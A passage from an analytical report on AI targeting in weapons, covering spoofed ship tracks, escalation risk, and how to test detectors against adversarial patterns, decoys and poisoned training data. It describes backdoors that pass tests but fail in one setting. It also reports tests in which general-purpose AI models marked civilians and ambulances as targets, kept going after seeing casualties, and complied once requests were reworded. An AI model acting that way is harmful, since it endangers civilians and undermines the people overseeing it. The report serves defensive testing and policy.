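He admits that the scenarios could end differently. State B might trace the false pictures in time, or State A might reassure it through a private channel. The third party also takes a big risk, because it could end up with two nuclear-armed enemies if either state discovers who was responsible.

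### Warships that were somewhere else

Somebody has already faked evidence of military movements on a large scale. Ships broadcast their positions by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS) to avoid collisions. Public websites collect these positions from many contributors and share them with other services. In February 2021, the sites showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic Sea, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false.

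In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, Bjorn Bergman describes a technical pattern that he found in the Swedish data and then searched for elsewhere. Between August 2020 and July 2021, it appeared in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European. Bergman checked 15 of them against satellite pictures, and none had a ship at the false position. On one day in September 2020, their tracks showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other large warships sailing together off Ireland, but a satellite picture of the area showed none of them.

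Confirmed and suspected false tracks showed 11 warships from NATO and allied countries inside Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. One showed the destroyer USS Roosevelt going four nautical miles into Russian waters near Kaliningrad. Other suspected false tracks showed two Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters.

In the most dangerous case, in June 2021, false AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching within two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. A live webcam showed both ships docked in Odesa, about 180 miles away. Five days later, Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said it fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied.

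Nobody has established who made the false tracks in the Sevastopol case, and analysts disagree about who did it and why. Global Fishing Watch doesn't name a culprit. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* links this kind of spoofing to Russia and suggests it might have been mischief or a way to build up evidence of NATO's hostile intent. A Danish naval analyst told Euronews (2021) that it was probably meant to show the two crews that somebody was watching them. The Wilson Center's *Symbolism of Military Diplomacy* treats it as a feint by the British and Dutch ships themselves. Analysts can't agree on the culprit even in a case where nobody was hurt, so two governments are unlikely to agree within hours of a deadly strike.

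The false tracks appeared on websites, not in weapons systems, and a Russian coastal radar would have shown no ships approaching Sevastopol. The danger would be greater if a military fed public ship data into an AI system that looks for threats, or relied on that data far from its own radars. False tracks are also hard to filter out. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) reports that a program that only looks for ships making impossible jumps flags many vessels in the raw data. Some of these are just transmitters that share a placeholder identity, with labels such as "NATO SHIP".

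### Why most incidents don't lead to war

Sceptics point out that many worse incidents haven't led to war. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare because leaders decide how to respond and often try to calm things down. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States didn't retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. Russia didn't go to war over the Il-20 shot down off Syria. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers without starting a war between the United States and Iran. Israel and the United States did go to war with Iran, but more than a year later.

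Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, argue that a military mishap can be a pretext for war but not its cause. If they are right, a false target won't make two governments fight when neither wants to. It could still give an excuse to a government that has already decided on war, and that government could even plant the false target itself.

Some researchers also doubt that AI will make crises less stable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that arguments about AI accidents and escalation generally make strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. Leaders who aren't sure what happened may wait instead of striking. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it somewhat likely that AI in smaller conflicts will make a war between great powers more probable. It leaves unresolved a similar objection from history, that Cold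 War leaders managed to de-escalate under great pressure.

That record comes mostly from incidents in which leaders had hours or days to think. It is also weak evidence of what would happen if incidents became much more common. Suppose each deadly incident has a 0.5% chance of leading to war. With ten incidents, the chance of at least one war is about 5%, but with 100 it is about 39%. An adversary who can reliably fool a widely used weapon could increase the number of incidents without making any one of them more dangerous.

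Deception can also help leaders avoid a war. Leys expects states that want to avoid one to blame a shot on a technical fault, whether or not there was one. India and Pakistan have used false accounts of events to calm border disputes, because these can let each government tell its public that it didn't back down. Blaming a third party's deception might be even more convenient, since the deployer wouldn't have to admit that its weapon was faulty and the victims' government could direct its anger at the third party.

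Blaming an attack on a false target can calm a dispute only if the other government is willing to accept the explanation. The deployer makes the dispute worse if it instead accuses the country whose people it has just killed of staging the false target. And if a government's weapons keep firing at false targets, its rival may stop believing the explanation and treat the next shot as deliberate.

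## How can a weapon be tested for this before it is fielded?

A deployer can find out how easily its weapon fires at false targets before an adversary does, but only by testing the weapon against them. Most published experiments on deceiving aerial detectors hide a real vehicle and measure how often the detector still finds it, so a weapon can do well in such a test and still fire at a bus that has been made to look like a target.

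### How a good score can mislead

A detector that labelled every vehicle a tank would get a perfect score in a test of evasion, because it would never miss one. Developers who want to pass such a test have a reason to make their detector label more vehicles as tanks, for example by lowering its threshold or training it to accept partial signs of a tank. Zhao and colleagues suspected a similar trade-off in their stop-sign tests of Mask R-CNN.

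A detector can have high average accuracy and still make the errors that matter most. Suppose a test set has 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are ambulances. A detector that labels every ambulance a military vehicle and gets everything else right is 99.5% accurate. The score also doesn't measure how the detector would respond to ambulances with misleading patterns on them unless the test set includes some.

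Backdoors and other tampering with the training data are even harder to find with ordinary tests. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives the example of an attacker who tampers with stored training data so that a model performs well on test ranges but badly in one particular environment.

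### What the adversary knows and can touch

A test plan should begin by stating in writing what the adversary knows about the weapon and what the adversary can alter. In DARPA's SABER program, a government team attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team gets no passwords, no copy of the model and no pre-installed backdoors, so it has to gain any access it needs on its own. DARPA says most earlier experiments gave attackers full access to the model and complete control over its input, which may exaggerate how well the attacks would work in the field.

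A buyer needs tests both with and without full access to the weapon's AI model. Testers without access may fail to fool the weapon only because they have less skill or time than an enemy intelligence service. Testers with a copy of the model can search directly for its worst weaknesses. If they can fool the weapon only when they have the copy, its safety depends partly on keeping the model secret. That is risky for a drone, which may come down intact behind enemy lines.

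The statement should also set limits on the adversary's money and time. DARPA asks its researchers to justify each proposed attack by its performance, its cost and the time it takes to carry out. A pattern the size of a football field might fool the same detector as one that fits on a shopping bag, but the smaller pattern is much more practical to use in a market town.

### Which objects to put in front of it

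The testers then choose things that the weapon is likely to encounter but must not attack. For a drone that hunts missile launchers, these might be lorries, buses, ambulances, farm machinery and the deployer's own launchers. For a sentry gun, they would include people carrying tools, umbrellas and toys. The testers can use mannequins and keep live ammunition away from the range.

Testing a weapon on objects from one region may not show how well it will perform in another. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, says that Maven's first computer-vision models were trained on pictures taken in Afghanistan. When the US tried to use Maven to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia invaded, it was of little use until its developers added satellite pictures of Ukraine.

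Testers should show the system each civilian object in three versions: plain, with an adversarial pattern, and with an ordinary pattern of the same size and similar colours. The ordinary pattern, which APRICOT lacked, shows how many errors come from the adversarial design and how many from having any unusual pattern on the roof. Testers should also include realistic dummies and count them separately, because human reviewers are less likely to reject them.

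The developer shouldn't see the altered objects before the test. Otherwise it could train the model to recognise those particular objects, and the weapon would pass without being any safer against new ones.

### Counting false targets

Precision is a poor basis for a safety limit, because it depends on how many real targets are nearby. A detector that makes one false report a day has a precision of 95% if it also finds 19 real launchers, and 0% if there are none. The number of false reports per hour or per square kilometre doesn't have this problem. An hourly rate suits a sentry gun watching one street, and a rate by area suits a drone searching a region.

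Testers should count objects instead of frames, since a lorry that stays in view for 20 seconds could otherwise produce hundreds of false reports. They should also fly the same routes with and without the attack. The table uses invented numbers for a drone that searches 200 square kilometres in 50 hours.

| Condition | False targets reported | Per hour | Per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered objects | 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
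| 40 altered objects | 34 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The attack added 24 false targets, so it worked on 60% of the 40 altered objects. The buyer needs this percentage as well as the hourly rate, because the hourly rate depends on how many altered objects the testers put out. With 80 altered objects, the same detector would have reported about 58 false targets, or 1.16 per hour.

The results should also list separately how often the system mistakes friendly forces, civilians, and objects in empty places for targets, because a single total could hide a serious weakness. Two detectors could each make 30 errors, but mistaking 30 barrels in a desert for targets would waste ammunition, while mistaking 29 barrels and a school bus for targets could kill civilians.

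### Adding the second sensor and the operator

The testers repeat the trials with all the sensors the weapon will use, then with the people who will approve its strikes. They can't calculate the combined error rate by multiplying the separate ones. If an ordinary camera accepts 30% of patterned lorries as targets and a thermal camera accepts 30% of false targets in general, multiplying gives 9%. But a lorry is as warm as a launcher, so the thermal camera may accept nearly every lorry that the ordinary camera accepts, which would put the combined rate close to 30%.

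Operators should have their normal workload, screens and time limits, and shouldn't know which reports are false or how many there are. People who know a test involves deception will look for it more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift. The next table shows invented results for 300 encounters with each version of a civilian lorry.

| What the testers tried | Plain lorries accepted | Lorries with an ordinary pattern accepted | Lorries with an adversarial pattern accepted |
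|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 3 | 9 | 90 |
| Detector and thermal camera | 3 | 8 | 84 |
| Both sensors and an operator | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The thermal camera hardly helps, but the operators reject most of the false targets. They still approve strikes on six of the 300 lorries with adversarial patterns, or 2%. The testers also have to present real launchers and count how many strikes on them the operators approve.

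### How many trials are enough?

Before the test begins, while nobody knows whether the weapon will pass, the deployer should set the highest rate of wrongly approved strikes at which it would still field the weapon. For example, a deployer might expect its drones to meet 500 altered civilian vehicles a year and accept at most one wrongly approved strike per 1,000 such encounters. That limit allows an average of one strike on a civilian vehicle every two years. The lorry results above exceed it by a factor of 20.

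Showing that a weapon meets such a strict limit takes many trials. If the true chance of a wrong strike is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n

To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need 2,995 trials without a wrong strike. If p were 0.001, a run that long with no wrong strikes would happen only 5% of the time. The operators approved no strikes on the 300 plain lorries, but with so few trials p could still be as high as 1%.

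A test that allows no errors will also reject many good weapons. The table shows how often a weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would pass. Allowing an error or two lets more good weapons pass without weakening the limit, but it takes more trials.

| Wrong strikes allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the better weapon passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
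| 2 | about 6,300 | 97% |

Running 2,995 trials at ten minutes each takes about 500 hours. Simulation is much faster, but RAND's patterns worked well digitally but poorly in the desert, so testers would have to repeat a sample of the trials outdoors and check that the results match the simulation.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Filming 30 altered lorries 100 times each gives 3,000 recordings but tests only 30 patterns. If none of the 30 works, up to 10% of similar patterns still might. An adversary also looks for a pattern that works and uses it as often as it can, rather than choosing patterns at random.

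The deployer therefore needs a second limit, on the success rate of the most successful pattern. If 29 patterns never work and one works every time, the average success rate is only 3%, but the weapon isn't safe to field. Passing both limits would show only that the test team didn't find a reliable attack with the time and access it had.

### Civilians marked as targets without any deception

An adversary doesn't need to alter anything if a model already marks civilians as targets. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026), Vals AI, a company that compares AI models, describes tests of general-purpose models on military pictures that contained no objects designed to deceive the models.

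In one test, researchers built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They placed almost 200 camera views in it and asked models to mark targets in pictures from attack, bomber and observation drones. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or unable to fight as targets.

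In a longer test, models reported whether people were visible at a series of locations. Each time a model reported people, a simulated strike followed, and the model then received a picture of the result. Most models continued after seeing casualties. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also chose where the drone went next. It continued through all 30 locations and received pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports.

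The third test used real satellite pictures of Minab, and many models marked the school that the United States had bombed in February. About half of the models identified targets immediately, and almost all did so after the researchers reworded the request (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*).

Vals AI was mainly testing whether models would refuse to help, so these results aren't false-positive rates. It didn't measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real US military systems, and most of the drone pictures were computer-generated. A model that marked an ambulance may have mistaken it for a military vehicle, or may have recognised it and marked it anyway. A buyer could distinguish these errors by asking the model to name each object before asking which ones are targets. Better resistance to adversarial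 patterns would help only with mistaken identification.

The tests are still relevant to weapons buyers, because US forces have reportedly used a general-purpose model, Claude, inside Maven. Researchers at the AI Now Institute had warned against such uses in 2024. They argued, according to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, that these models work well where false positives do little harm, such as in choosing who receives an advertisement, but that a false positive in military surveillance could lead to an innocent person's death. The US Navy's chief information officer had also called commercial models of this kind "not recommended for operational use cases".

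### What US rules and programmes require

A party to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of a new weapon, but the treaty sets no error rate that the weapon must meet. The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. It sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful.

The directive covers induced false positives but doesn't name them. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the possible causes of a failure. It defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damaged people or objects the operators hadn't meant to target. That definition includes a strike on a bus disguised as a target, but also a strike caused by a software bug, so a programme could test thoroughly for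 bugs without ever testing its weapon against disguised objects.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published it by early December. The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI while making sure that fielded systems are robust and controllable, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It also requires tests of security and reliability, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

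In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent enemy manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". Gallego also suggested that an enemy could gain more than the immediate deaths, because an allied country may close its bases or airspace to US forces if an American weapon kills people there.

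Congress may require more of this testing by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished in June, would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries". The same office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Running thousands of trials takes staff, test ranges and time, so the office might struggle to test these weapons properly after such a cut.

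The Pentagon has established procedures for testing whether hackers can break into a system, but DARPA wrote in 2025 that the Pentagon had no equivalent for attacks on AI. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to develop one. DARPA plans two nine-month exercises. In the first month of each, the government team attacks a system with existing tools, and in the third, sixth and ninth months it tries new ones. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract to work on the programme.

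In one exercise, the attackers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, they try to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. Creating false targets isn't the stated goal of either exercise, but attackers might slow the vehicle by making it detect an obstacle that isn't there, and a drone that attacks the wrong object has failed its mission. A drone that misses its target has also failed, so a mission success rate doesn't distinguish between these two errors. DARPA could fix this easily by recording what each drone attacked. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown, and gives patches "for evasion" as an example of earlier research.

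### Certification before purchase

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to show, among other things, that a system is robust and that people can oversee it. They would also have to deliver a model card, a standard document that lists the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the system has passed its tests, its known failures, and the uses it isn't certified for.

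The group argues that certification has to come early because buyers can change little once a weapon is in service. By then the developer has chosen the training data, units depend on the weapon, and the programme has political supporters. Another reason is that poisoned data could teach a model to label civilian vehicles as military ones, which the group warns operators would have no way to notice in real time. But the group's proposal doesn't set a maximum error rate. A developer could list "may report civilian vehicles with unusual markings" as a known failure and still win the contract, unless the certificate also includes a limit like those in the test plan.

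Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further in one respect, calling for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It doesn't propose a certificate, but it recommends that states develop common good practice for testing, legal reviews and audits. It argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that withdrawing a faulty system later isn't enough, because developers shouldn't use real people to find out how the system behaves. It also accepts that tests reveal only some of the ways AI can fail. This supports its case for caution, but it also means that even a long certification process would miss some weaknesses.

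The objection to such testing is that threats change faster than test cycles. In October 2026, Hegseth issued a directive to speed up purchases of counter-drone weapons. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. A corrected version of the guidance followed in November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes it as an attempt to reform historically lengthy approvals.

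Delaying a weapon for testing can also kill people, because a city under drone attack may be safer with an interceptor that sometimes chases a decoy than with none. A certificate can also go out of date quickly. RAND estimated that a software update takes days to weeks, while one SABER exercise takes nine months. If every update needed a full exercise, the deployer would either keep using a model with a known weakness or ignore the rule.

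The objection is much weaker for weapons that attack people or vehicles on the ground, where a false target is more likely to be a bus than a foam drone. It also doesn't justify using a weapon everywhere at once. A deployer could field an interceptor over open sea after a short test, and allow it near airliners or friendly aircraft only after a longer one. The model card's list of uncertified uses would work for this approach, as long as commanders have to follow it.

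Updates can go through a shorter test. The deployer keeps recordings from the full test and runs each new version of the model on them, which takes hours instead of months. If the new version accepts more civilian objects as targets than the old one, the deployer delays the update. Developers will gradually learn to pass a fixed set of recordings, so the testers have to keep some secret and add new attacks regularly. Recordings also can't show whether operators would notice a new kind of mistake, so occasional smaller trials with people are still necessary.

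### Monitoring and retesting in the field

After fielding, the deployer can compare the weapon's rate of false reports with the rate from the test. The drone in the earlier example made 10 false reports in 50 hours without an attack. If false reports occur independently at that rate, 20 or more in 50 hours would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. A unit that sees 20 should look for a cause, especially if the reports come from one place or involve similar objects. The cause may be something other than an attack, such as snow or a new type of lorry.

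This works only if someone finds out which reports were false. NATO's confirmed strikes in Kosovo suggest that deployers can count dummies as real kills, which would make the false-report rate look low when the deception is working best. The deployer can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of reports, whether or not they led to a strike, with a different sensor or, where possible, on the ground.

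Near misses can give an earlier warning than strikes. In the lorry example, operators stopped 78 of the 84 false targets that had passed both sensors, so a deployer that recorded only wrong strikes would learn about six cases instead of 84. The Senate committee's draft bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For this purpose, each entry would need the original sensor data, the model version and a field for suspected deception.

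A deployer should retest the weapon after changing the model or a sensor, moving the weapon to a new region, or capturing a new kind of decoy or pattern. The deployer should also be able to suspend every weapon that runs the same model, or require a person to approve each shot, during the tests.

Changes in procedure also need testing. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire. Days later, a tactical director ordered the launchers back to ready status as a preparatory step, which automatically started the engagement that killed the US Navy pilot. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the director had either forgotten or never known that this would happen. Rehearsing the new procedure with a simulated target could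 have exposed the problem.
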